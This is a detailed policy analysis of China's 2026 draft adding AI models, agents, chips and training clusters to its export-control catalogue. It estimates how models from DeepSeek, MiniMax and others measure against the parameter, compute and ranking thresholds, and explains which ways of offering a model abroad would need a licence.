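The phrase "at the time of export" is especially hard to apply to open releases, because a developer exports the model when it publishes the weights, and often nobody outside the company has evaluated it by then. Read literally, the test could never apply to a brand-new model. The ministry probably doesn't intend that, and many developers offer a model through an API first, which gives evaluators time to rank it.

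### How much compute is 10²⁶ FLOP?

According to the Economic Observer article, the six in the rule of thumb for training compute is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. About two are used when the model makes its prediction, and about four when the training software works out how to correct the error.

Suppose a developer trains a sparse model, one that uses only some of its parameters on each token. It uses 50 billion of them at a time, and the training data is 40 trillion tokens:

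6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about an eighth of the threshold. To reach 10²⁶, the developer would have to train the same model on about 333 trillion tokens, or a model with about 417 billion active parameters on the same data.

*10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an August 2026 article in TMTPost (钛媒体), gives the example of a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters, 1 trillion of them active, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it would take 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the compute threshold, even though the model has five times the threshold number of parameters.

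Reaching the threshold would also take a lot of hardware. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open model from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The Economic Observer calculated that training it in three months would take about 12,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take about 32,000 chips running at the same speed. DeepSeek did the main training of its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a cut-down version of the H100 for the Chinese market.

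The rule of thumb covers only the main training run. Developers now use a good deal of compute afterwards on reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. They also use existing models to write training data for new ones. The published accounts of the draft refer to the "amount of computation" (计算量), which could include both of these or neither. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, has the same 10²⁶ figure but explicitly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

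### Core data and important data

The two data entries apply to models of any size, as the October 22 post points out. "Core data" and "important data" were already legal categories before the draft.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the national economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is a lower and broader category. Under the State Council's regulations on network data security, in force since January 2025, it is data from particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger any of the following if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or misused it:

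- national security;
- the running of the economy;
- social stability;
- public health and safety.

Ministries and local governments draw up catalogues of the important data in their own sectors and regions.

A model trained on core data and then offered as a service would be a prohibited technology, and one trained on important data would be restricted. A mining company's small model could therefore need an export licence because the company trained it on detailed geological surveys, while a much larger general chatbot could need none.

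The draft contains no entry banning exports of China's best models, though English-language coverage could easily give that impression. A researcher quoted in Global Times said that the draft prohibits "core large models" and restricts "important large models", but in the Chinese wording, "core" and "important" describe the data.

Neither DeepSeek nor MiniMax is likely to have trained a general model on core data, which should not be on the open internet. They are more likely to have used important data, because a developer collecting trillions of tokens from the web cannot check every document. The reported wording sets no minimum amount, so one leaked government spreadsheet might, in theory, be enough to bring a model under the draft.

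China's 2024 provisions on cross-border data flows suggest a narrower reading. Under them, a company doesn't have to declare data as important for a data-export review unless the authorities have told the company that the data is important or publicly designated it as such. If the commerce ministry took the same approach, ordinary web text would rarely make a model restricted.

Further training could change a model's status. For example, a hospital group could download DeepSeek's V4-Pro and train it on health records that the authorities have classified as important data. The resulting model would be a restricted technology if the group offered it as a service, even though anyone can download the original.

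### Agents

An agent is a system in which a model plans a task and carries it out, usually by operating other software. The draft sets performance levels for three abilities, and Nanfengchuang reports that meeting the conditions for any one of them would be enough to make the technology restricted:

| Ability | Scale | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 steps | At least 80 percent accuracy in breaking it down; at least 90 percent success on the steps |
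| Coordination | At least 60 agents working at once | Takes no more than twice as long as a single agent; at least 85 percent consistency |
| Tool use | At least 200 third-party tools | At least 90 percent accuracy in choosing tools; at least 90 percent success when combining three or more |

These levels are less demanding than they look. An agent that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time could meet the planning test, yet it would complete only about 12 percent of 20-step tasks (0.9²⁰) if every step had to work. Real agents would do better because they can notice a mistake and try again. By comparison, the August TMTPost article describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as working alone for five hours and directing dozens of other agents.

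The percentages also depend heavily on the tasks. An agent that books meetings correctly 95 percent of the time might complete only 40 percent of software repairs correctly. Without a standard set of tasks, two honest developers could test the same agent and disagree about whether it needed a licence.

The same entry also covers systems that make fast decisions in changing situations. To qualify, a system must plan at least 20 steps ahead or run at least 10 agents at once. It must also control at least 10 units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds and beat 90 percent of humans on standard game benchmarks.

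According to the magazine Nanfengchuang, this is probably aimed at military technology but might also cover game-playing AI from companies such as Tencent and NetEase. The magazine says their systems already beat 99 percent of top human players at games like *Honor of Kings* and *StarCraft II*. The games themselves would remain free to export.

An agent that meets the performance levels becomes a prohibited technology if its specific or main use is in a highly sensitive setting. 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), a report on the financial site Wallstreetcn, gives as examples defence, core government work and critical information infrastructure, which means systems such as power grids and payment networks whose failure would do serious damage. A company could therefore apply for a licence to export a general office agent, but not a version built mainly for running China's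 power grid.

### Chips and clusters

The chip entries cover designs for AI processors, flash memory and memory chips. Nanfengchuang mentions conditions including a manufacturing process of 14 nanometres or below, support for floating-point arithmetic, and advanced chip packaging and bonding. Global Times specifies AI chips that combine several pieces of silicon, either side by side on a shared base (2.5D) or in a stack (3D).

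The 14-nanometre threshold is easy to meet, since leading chipmakers passed it about a decade ago. Nanfengchuang expects the entries to cover the core designs of Huawei's chip division HiSilicon, the AI chip designer Cambricon and the memory maker CXMT. These companies would need a licence to transfer those designs, for instance to a joint venture with a foreign partner, but not to sell finished chips.

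The cluster entries apply to systems with more than 10,000 accelerators, the processors that perform most AI computation. They cover high-speed links between chips and between machines, ways to keep training running through failures, communication scheduling, and methods for combining different kinds of chip in one cluster.

This know-how is valuable because the processors in a training cluster exchange results after every step, so a fault in one can stop the rest. The Economic Observer reports that Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, on about 16,000 chips, stopped unexpectedly once every three hours on average. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

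Neither DeepSeek nor MiniMax sells chips, so the chip entries probably don't affect them directly. The cluster entries could apply to DeepSeek's DeepInfer software, but only if it contains scheduling or communication technology for clusters of the specified size.

### DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to both Nanfengchuang and 谢's *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题* (2026), a column on the technology site DoNews. This is 80 percent of the parameter threshold.

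Its training compute can be estimated from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, which DeepSeek built by training V3 further.

If V4-Pro uses the same share of its parameters as V3, about 5.5 percent, then 88 billion are active. With 40 trillion training tokens, its compute would be:

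6 × (8.8 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This estimate uses assumed values for the active share and the number of tokens. It is probably too high, because developers have tended to make newer models sparser. V4-Pro would need almost five times as much training data to reach the threshold, so the conclusion holds even if the assumptions are somewhat wrong.

It is less clear whether V4-Pro meets the ranking test. Nanfengchuang puts it in the global top ten but names no leaderboard. The DoNews column, from June, cites an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, which put V4-Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. It could still be in the top ten if few companies are ahead of it. The test would make little practical difference to V4-Pro, because its weights are already public and therefore exempt.

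DeepSeek also has a newer model, V4.1 Flash 1017. Artificial Analysis' *大型开放权重 AI 模型比较(>150B)*, which compares only open models with more than 150 billion parameters, places Kimi K3.1 Pro and V4.1 Flash in the top two. If V4.1 Flash is second among all open models, it is in the global top ten only when no more than eight closed models score higher. Several American companies each offer several models, so it may or may not be in the top ten.

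The "1017" in the name looks like a date, as in DeepSeek's earlier R1-0528. If so, this version dates from 17 October, the day after interim registration began. That would make it an obvious candidate for the registration Yuyuan Tantian reported, though neither DeepSeek nor the account has said which model was registered.

### MiniMax's models

The best figures for MiniMax are for an older model, M2, which the company released openly in October 2025. M2 has 230 billion parameters and uses 10 billion per token. Even if we assume it was trained on 40 trillion tokens, its training compute would be 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.4 percent of the threshold.

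To reach 2 trillion parameters, MiniMax would have had to build a model almost nine times as large within a year. This is possible but would be a very big jump. By comparison, DeepSeek's largest model grew about 2.4 times in the roughly sixteen months between V3 and V4-Pro.

The training compute of H3, the multimodal model from August, can't be estimated in the same way, because its size may not be close to M2's and the six-operations rule works less well for some methods of generating video. The ranking test is the most likely way for H3 to fall under the draft, if the ministry accepts video leaderboards. Chinese video generators, including MiniMax's Hailuo, have often ranked near the top of these.

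The models could also fall under the draft's entry for agents. MiniMax designed M2 mainly for coding and agents, and a system built around its successors could meet the planning or tool-use levels with far fewer than 2 trillion parameters. The same applies to DeepSeek. A company may therefore register a model because of what the model can do with tools, so registration does not show that it passed one of the three tests for large models.

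### Larger Chinese models

Several other Chinese models clearly meet the parameter test. The Beijing News (新京报) report *模型参数越来越大 国产算力如何适配？* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3 and 2.4 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3.8. The August TMTPost article gives 3.5 trillion for Qwen3.8 instead, but both figures are above the threshold. Nanfengchuang adds ERNIE 5.0, a closed model from the search company Baidu.

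K3's compute is also an estimate. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 used 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters per token. If K3 used the same share, it would use about 90 billion, and training it on 40 trillion tokens would take around 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little over a fifth of the compute threshold.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute | Parameter or compute test | Ranking test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
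| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | About 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | Meets neither | Met, according to Nanfengchuang |
| MiniMax M2 (2025) | 230 billion | About 2.4 × 10²⁴ (estimate) | Meets neither | Unlikely by October 2026 |
| MiniMax H3 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Possible, if video rankings count |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | About 2.2 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | Meets the parameter test | Unclear |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion (3.5 trillion in TMTPost) | Unknown | Meets the parameter test | Unclear |
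| ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion | Unknown | Meets the parameter test | Unclear |

Chinese models seem far more likely to reach the parameter threshold than the compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the older Qwen3-Max was trained with about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure the Economic Observer cites. Chinese developers train with less compute partly because of American export controls on chips.

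### How well do the tests measure what matters?

A compute threshold misses capable models that developers trained efficiently. DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and matched or beat it on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, one of the strongest models in the world in August 2025. If that is right, GPT-5 would have fallen below China's compute threshold. The problem gets worse each year because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

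The ministry would also have trouble checking a compute figure. It cannot work out the figure from the weights, so it would depend on the developer's records. Parameters are much easier to verify, since anyone with the weights can count them.

But a parameter count is an especially poor guide to the capability of sparse models. In 2021, Alibaba trained a sparse model called M6 on 512 processors for ten days. It had 10 trillion parameters, five times the draft's threshold, yet today's small open models easily outperform it, according to TMTPost. A dense model, which uses every parameter on every token, could pass the compute threshold with 500 billion parameters, a quarter of the parameter threshold. Training it on 40 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

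A developer can also keep its model just below the parameter threshold. If a licence is slow or uncertain, the developer has an obvious reason to stop at 1.9 trillion parameters, and the resulting model might be just as good.

The ranking test is the only one of the three that measures capability directly, and it can cover an efficient model that the other two miss. It also needs no revision as models improve. But a model's legal status could change while the model stays the same. Suppose a Chinese model is ninth when its developer starts negotiating a licence with a foreign customer. Two American companies then release new models, it drops to eleventh, and the developer no longer needs permission under this test. A developer could also start to need permission because a leaderboard changed its method or removed some entries.

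The October 22 post describes the numerical indicators as a clear and uniform standard for companies. That is fair for the parameter threshold, but the leaderboard ranking is less clear. A company whose model ranks eighth on one leaderboard and fifteenth on another would still have to ask the ministry whether the draft covers it.

The ministry will need to revise the fixed thresholds regularly to keep the list as narrow as it describes. In the statement that Wallstreetcn reproduces, it promised to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, but it set no timetable. It may have to raise the parameter threshold first, because three Chinese models already exceed 2 trillion parameters.

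## Which ways of offering a Chinese model abroad would need a licence?

Under the draft, a developer would need an ordinary licence to put a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers or to sell the technology to a foreign buyer. It could publish the weights with an automatic licence, which would involve less scrutiny, and it might also get an automatic licence to run the model in its own cloud abroad. It would not need a licence to serve foreign users from China through an API, an app, a web page or a software subscription.

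### The ministry's test

A way of offering a model abroad would need a licence if it moves restricted technology from inside China to outside it. In its question-and-answer statement, the commerce ministry applied this test to the most common ways of selling a model abroad, but left some out. For those, the table relies on the kinds of export that Announcement 48 already requires companies to register, and on the plain meaning of "prohibited".

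| Route | Restricted technology | Prohibited technology |
|---|---|---|
| API calls | Outside the rules | Unclear |
| Apps and web pages | Outside the rules | Unclear |
| Software subscriptions | Outside the rules | Unclear |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the rules | Probably banned |
| Local deployment on a customer's servers abroad | Ordinary licence | Banned |
| Deployment on the company's own cloud abroad | May get an automatic licence | Banned |
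| Open release | Automatic licence | Banned |
| Technology already public | Outside the rules | Outside the rules |
| Sale of patents to a foreign buyer | Ordinary licence | Banned |
| Sale of the company to a foreign owner | Probably an ordinary licence | Probably banned |

A model that meets none of the draft's conditions could go abroad by any of these routes without a licence under the catalogue.

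Three entries are "unclear" because the ministry's wording excludes API calls, apps and subscriptions only for restricted models. A prohibited model served from China doesn't leave the country either, so the test suggests the same answer. But the draft describes the prohibited large model as one trained on core data and then offered as a service, so a developer would be unwise to assume it could offer that service to foreigners.

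### Serving foreign users from China

A software subscription, often called SaaS, lets a customer use a program that runs on the supplier's servers. The program might use a model to draft contracts or answer customer emails. Technically this is very close to an API or an app, and the model's weights stay where they are.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, suggests that this exclusion could let developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing gains more oversight of sensitive transfers. That is right for a developer whose servers are in China. But many companies put servers near their customers to shorten delays or comply with local data laws, and an API that runs in Frankfurt needs a copy of the weights there. The rules would not cover the customer's requests, but sending the weights to Germany would be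 local deployment abroad. Whether a company's API business needs a licence therefore depends on where its servers are.

A foreign developer can also copy some of a model's ability through an API, without having the weights. It can collect a large number of the model's answers and train its own model on them, a method called distillation. The ministry made no exception for this, so the Chinese developer would be responsible for forbidding it in its terms of use and watching for suspicious customers.

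### Lightweight versions on a device

The ministry also excluded "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device. This doesn't fit the test well, because the weights do leave China when someone in Jakarta downloads an app with a model inside it. The ministry gave no reason, but it probably excluded this kind of deployment because a model on a phone has to be small.

Developers can shrink a model by distilling it into a smaller one or by quantising it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on a good phone. A model at the draft's threshold of 2 trillion parameters would take up 1,000 gigabytes, which is too large for a phone.

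Neither the announcement's main text nor the ministry's statement defines "lightweight". The Chinese phrase refers to the user's end of the connection (端侧), which would normally include phones, laptops and cars. It is less clear whether it includes a user's powerful workstation running a compressed 200-billion-parameter model that takes up 100 gigabytes.

The exclusion causes a more serious problem for models trained on important data. These would be restricted whatever their size, but the exclusion covers lightweight versions of restricted models. Read literally, it would let a company put a small model trained on important data on thousands of foreign phones. Researchers have shown that people can sometimes extract pieces of a model's training data, so this is hard to reconcile with restricting such models.

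### A customer's servers and the company's own cloud

Local deployment of a restricted model on a customer's servers is the clearest case for an ordinary licence. Because the customer holds the weights, the developer can no longer be sure who copies them. Nanfengchuang describes the controlled activity a little more narrowly, as "substantive" local deployment of restricted models that are not yet public. The condition that the models are not yet public follows from the exemption for public technology. The word "substantive" does not appear in the ministry's answer, and a developer shouldn't rely on it.

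The two ministries proposed automatic licences for biomedical licensing arrangements that don't transfer ownership. They proposed nothing similar for AI, so a developer that licenses a restricted model to a foreign customer would probably have to follow the ordinary procedure, even if it keeps every patent and copyright.

Deploying a model on the company's own cloud abroad is also an export, because the weights leave China. But the ministry gave it as an example of a situation where the risk is relatively controllable and an automatic licence may be available. The developer can decide who logs in to its own machines and can delete the weights if something goes wrong.

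The ministry did not explain how much of the cloud a company has to own. Elsewhere in the same statement, it offered automatic licences for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves abroad. Taken together, the two phrases leave several common arrangements in doubt:

- A developer that builds and runs a data centre in Malaysia clearly qualifies.
- A developer that owns its servers but rents the building probably qualifies, although it did not build the centre.
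- A developer that rents servers from Alibaba's cloud business in Singapore is using a Chinese company's own cloud, but not its own.
- A developer that rents servers from an American cloud company is the least likely to qualify, because a foreign company controls the machines and has to obey a foreign government.

A strict reading would favour big companies. Alibaba both develops models and runs data centres abroad, so it could use the quicker procedure. A start-up with an equally good model would have to rent servers and apply for an ordinary licence.

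It is also unclear whether moving the weights again once they are abroad would need a licence. If the developer copies its model from its own cloud in Malaysia to a customer in Germany, the transfer does not meet the literal test, because the file was already outside China. The ministry is unlikely to accept that argument, since licensing Chinese technology for use abroad is an export that companies already have to register, wherever the file is. It could prevent such transfers by making the first licence conditional on the weights staying where they are.

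### Who would get an automatic licence?

Besides the own-cloud case, the ministry listed five kinds of AI export that would qualify for an automatic licence or a similar simplified procedure:

- open release of AI technology;
- computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad;
- sending chip designs to factories abroad for manufacture;
- joint research and development that uses resources abroad;
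- taking part in the drafting of international standards.

The simplified procedure is useful, for example, to a company that designs AI processors but has no factory. The company must give its design files to a manufacturer, which may be in another country. Without the procedure, it might need an ordinary licence to get its own chips made.

The ministry describes the procedure as *ji bao ji chu* (即报即出), roughly "report it and it goes". A developer that published a restricted model without reporting it would still be breaking the rules, even if the ministry would have allowed the release the same day.

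Joint research is probably the easiest category to stretch. It would naturally cover a Chinese developer sharing unpublished weights with a university laboratory in Zurich. But a commercial customer could also call its deployment a joint research project, and the ministry has not published a way to tell the two apart. The October 22 post mentions the need to stop sensitive technology from leaking under cover of business cooperation, so people writing about the policy are at least aware of the risk.

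Exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, would get "more convenience and support" if they were for training, technology sharing or joint rule-making. The ministry did not specify whether this meant automatic licences or only faster handling of ordinary applications.

### Technology that is already public

The controls would not cover AI technology that is already public through an open release or an academic paper. DeepSeek's V4-Pro would clearly be exempt. Nanfengchuang notes that its complete weights are on Hugging Face, the American website where most developers share models, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. The magazine also expects the openly released versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max to be exempt, despite their size.

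Baidu's similarly large ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exemption does not apply. Baidu could sell foreign customers access to the model through an API hosted in China without a licence, but would need one to install it on their servers.

The exemption covers only what the developer has published. V4-Pro's weights are public, but they don't contain everything DeepSeek knows about training such a model, so the exemption wouldn't cover its engineers teaching a foreign partner their unpublished methods. Nor would it cover a version of Kimi K3 that Moonshot trained further in Beijing for one foreign bank, because only the original weights are public. The bank's version would have as many parameters as the original.

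Some models are public but restricted. A developer may let anyone download the weights but forbid commercial use, or may bar users in certain countries. In copyright law, "public domain" usually means that nobody holds exclusive rights. The ministry must mean something looser, because models under the MIT licence still have copyright owners. The most natural reading is that technology is in the public domain if anyone can get it, but this is not clear from the main text.

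The technology in an academic paper is exempt once the paper is published. But the five kinds of export that the ministry listed for automatic licences do not include publishing a paper, so a researcher with a new method for a restricted technology cannot tell what is required before submitting it to a conference abroad. The list ends with the Chinese equivalent of "and so on", which may be meant to cover such cases.

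### Selling the company or its patents

China's Regulations on Technology Import and Export count the transfer of a patent to a foreign party as a technology export. Under the draft, a company would therefore need an ordinary licence to sell its patents on a restricted technology abroad, and could not sell patents on a prohibited one. Patents are already published, but the ministries listed transfers of intellectual property among the exports that companies must register, which suggests they care about who owns a technology as well as who can read about it.

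Selling the whole company does not fit the movement test, because the weights could stay on the same server in Hangzhou while control of them passed to a buyer in California. Interim registration still covers such a change of control. The ministry has not confirmed that these sales would later require a licence, but it would be strange to register them for a few months and then stop regulating them.

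Even if a seller gets an export licence, the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks could still block such a sale. Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. According to Nanfengchuang, the office blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus declared the deal over in August. The office blocked it before even a draft of the AI entries existed.

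This rule would not apply to ordinary share trading. A foreign fund that buys 1 percent of MiniMax in Hong Kong, for example, does not become its actual controller.

### One model, three routes

This example assumes that the revised catalogue is in force. A developer in Hangzhou has an unpublished model of 2.4 trillion parameters, which is restricted because of its size. The developer used no core or important data to train it.

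In January, the developer starts selling API access to foreign customers from its servers in Hangzhou. It needs no export licence, no matter how many customers it has or where they are.

In March, the developer wants to run the model in a data centre in Singapore. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.4 terabytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy them in about 32 minutes. Copying the weights to Singapore counts as the export. If the developer built and runs the data centre, it can probably report the transfer and go ahead. If the data centre belongs to a bank that wants its own copy, the developer needs an ordinary licence, and the official time limits for getting one add up to 45 working days. Once the weights are in Singapore, answering requests from there needs no further licence.

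In June, the developer reports the release of the model's weights, gets an automatic licence and puts the files on a public website. Anyone, including the bank, can now download the model. The developer could also install this version on any other foreign customer's servers without a licence, because the technology is public.

The order of these steps matters. If the bank's application is still under review after eight weeks, the developer can publish the model and let the bank download it. The developer would lose the chance to charge for exclusive access, but would lose very little if it planned to publish anyway. DeepSeek normally releases its weights, so it would seldom need an ordinary licence for its models, while a company like Baidu would need one for every customer that wanted its closed model on local servers.

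Updates are another practical problem. If the developer improves the bank's private version once a month and each new version needs its own licence, it would have to apply twelve times a year. If each review took 45 working days, two or three applications would be pending at any time. One licence covering later versions would avoid this, but the ministry has not said whether it would issue such licences.

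### Can the state control an open release?

An open release is the hardest kind of export to control because nobody can undo it. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted a copy online, and Meta never managed to remove all the copies that followed.

The usual tools of export control also don't work for published weights. With an ordinary export licence, officials can consider the destination and the recipient, and refuse a customer they distrust. Published weights reach every country at once, including that customer's. Bank and customs checks don't help either. The ministry pointed out that exporters of solar technology need their export licence for foreign-exchange, banking, tax and customs procedures. A company selling access to its AI model abroad would probably go through similar checks, at least at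 the bank, but a free download involves no payment and doesn't pass through customs.

That leaves the period before publication, which disappears if the ministry grants the licence as soon as the developer reports the release. The automatic licence is then little more than a notice. The automatic licence also depends on the developer classifying its own model honestly. A model trained on core data would be prohibited and so ineligible for an automatic licence, but an official cannot tell from a form, or easily from the weights, what data the developer used.

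Yuyuan Tantian argues that openness and safety can go together for two reasons. Testing a large model costs far less than training one, so research institutes and governments can assess models that they could never have built. Open weights also let safety researchers around the world study a model directly and build tools cheaply. Both points are correct, but neither testing nor outside research gives the state control over a release. Tests help prevent harm only if someone runs them before the weights are released and can act on the results. If a researcher finds a dangerous flaw afterwards, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies remain. Open weights also let other people train a model to ignore its safety rules.

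A defender of the draft could reply that the state doesn't need to review every release closely. Officials learn from reporting which models are about to come out. If a model looked dangerous, the ministry could refuse it the simplified procedure and make the developer apply for an ordinary licence. Most releases would go ahead at once, and officials could concentrate on the few that worried them.

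The published text supports the part about information well, because a developer has to report a restricted model to get its automatic licence. The ministry would at least know about the release, though perhaps only hours beforehand.

The claim that the ministry could withhold the simplified procedure from one model has much less support. The best evidence is that the ministry promised "report it and it goes" only "basically" (基本), which leaves room for exceptions. But its wording is firmer for open release, to which an automatic licence "applies" (适用), than for the company's own cloud, to which one "may apply" (可适用). If the difference is deliberate, the ministry has kept more discretion over the cloud, the export it could still reverse.

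Existing law also suggests that officials could not refuse a model an automatic licence. Under the Foreign Trade Law, the ministry uses these licences to monitor trade in some freely traded goods, and it must grant one to any trader who applies properly. The AI version might work differently, because the draft would use automatic licences for restricted technology, and the purpose of restricting a technology is to let the state refuse its export.

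Reuters reported in July, according to AsiaOne, that the authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI possible limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. The draft did not adopt that idea for APIs. For open releases, the ministry has published no criteria for an exception and has not specified who would decide or how quickly. A temporary ban through the State Council would be very visible, and slow compared with the afternoon a developer needs to upload a model file.

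The final catalogue could fix much of this by requiring a waiting period. Ten working days between the report and the release would give officials time to run some tests and move a worrying model to the ordinary procedure. It would also end "report it and it goes" for the kind of export Chinese developers are best known for.

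## Why did Beijing propose the controls?

The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and that other economies already had similar controls. The risk of misuse explains some entries, such as the export ban on AI that writes malicious code, but the entries on chip design, computing clusters and general agents look more like an attempt to keep valuable know-how, and the companies that own it, under Chinese control. Bargaining with Washington may have influenced the timing, but the AI entries would give China little leverage.

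### How the catalogue came to cover AI

China created its catalogue of export-controlled technologies in 2001. By 2020 it had 150 categories, 33 prohibited and 117 restricted, according to *China Updates Its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export*, a note by the law firm Steptoe. The categories included techniques for making certain teas and raising pandas. The 2025 version still bans exports of the technology for making Xuan paper, a soft paper for calligraphy, according to CSET's translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

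AI entered the catalogue on 28 August 2020, in what Gulf News reported was the first revision in 12 years. The ministries added five AI technologies to an existing restricted entry on information processing, which CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology* (2020) translates:

- speech synthesis;
- interactive interfaces, including speech recognition;
- automated scoring of spoken language;
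- automated grading of exam papers;
- personalised recommendation based on data analysis.

TikTok depends on personalised recommendation to choose which video a user sees next. At the time, the US government had ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business, and ByteDance was in talks with several US companies. The day after the revision, Xinhua published an interview with Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing. He said that two of the additions might involve ByteDance's technology, and that the company should consider whether to suspend its negotiations and apply for a licence.

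The revision did not name TikTok or ByteDance, but it gave Beijing a say in a sale that Washington had ordered. CSET's translator thought that Xinhua had quoted an academic instead of an official so that the leadership could still allow the sale. None of the sales discussed in 2020 went through, though American court rulings and a change of president were also major reasons.

The ministries revised the catalogue again in December 2023 and July 2025. The codes show that the 2023 revision added a ban on exporting ethically controversial techniques for editing human embryos, eggs and sperm. The 2025 revision added battery and lithium technologies, removed traditional Chinese building techniques and changed nothing on AI.

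### What Beijing did earlier in 2026

In the months before the draft, the authorities took several steps to keep AI companies, their staff and their technology in China:

- March: the authorities barred the co-founders of the agent developer Manus, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*.
- 24 April: Bloomberg reported that regulators had told several technology firms to refuse American investment unless the government approved it. Reuters' *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) names Moonshot AI and another start-up, StepFun, among them, and mentions similar limits for ByteDance.
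- 27 April: the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus.
- 26 May: Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies needed official approval to travel abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) names Alibaba and DeepSeek.
- Early June: new rules tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data.

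Manus's agent ran on Western language models rather than one of its own, according to Crellin (2026) in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*. China therefore stood to lose the software that directed those models and the team that wrote it. The deal seems to have alarmed officials more widely, since The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money* traces the limits on American investment to it.

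The NDRC also acted late. According to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, Meta had already completed the purchase and put the technology into its own products, which made the deal hard to reverse. A duty to report technology before it leaves the country would have given officials an earlier chance to intervene.

None of these measures gave officials a routine way to stop a developer from releasing a model. The research firm Trivium China made this point in July in *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), and thought Beijing wanted powers like those Washington was using over American models. More than 700 generative models had completed the internet regulator's filing by the end of 2025, according to Lawfare, but the filing does not determine who abroad may have a model's weights.

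### The summer talks

In June and early July, the commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.AI and other technology companies about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Three people familiar with the talks described them to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The limits could have covered both closed and open models, and might have applied only to future ones. Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

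Later in July, the Financial Times reported more specific proposals, which TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarises. The ministry was considering whether to stop foreigners from downloading the weights of the best models but still let them use those models online. It also asked companies whether foreign manufacturers such as TSMC should be barred from making advanced chips from Chinese designs.

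The best-known proposal from this period was a system of three tiers for open-source AI:

1. Developers of basic tools would make a simple filing.
2. More advanced technology would go through a security review.
3. The most sensitive frontier models would be kept from public release or limited to use within China.

*Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, attributes a tiered scheme to the commerce ministry. But Reuters attributed the three tiers to legal experts, who had discussed them at a roundtable in May and published a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Reuters could not find out how the ministry's own restrictions would work and mentioned the roundtable only as a possible hint.

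The October draft is softer than most of these ideas:

| Idea in summer 2026 | Who was considering it | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Simple filing for basic open-source tools | Legal experts | No licence for unlisted technology |
| Security review for more advanced open-source technology | Legal experts | Automatic licence if the technology is restricted |
| No public release of the most sensitive models, or domestic use only | Legal experts | No ban based on a model's size or ranking |
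| No foreign downloads of the best models' weights | Commerce ministry | Automatic licence for open release |
| No manufacture abroad of advanced chips from Chinese designs | Commerce ministry | Automatic licence for sending designs to foreign factories |
| Limits on sending training data abroad | Commerce ministry | Entries for models trained on sensitive data, but no reported entry for the data itself |
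| Closer oversight of foreign acquisitions | Commerce ministry | Registration when a listed technology gets a foreign owner or controller |

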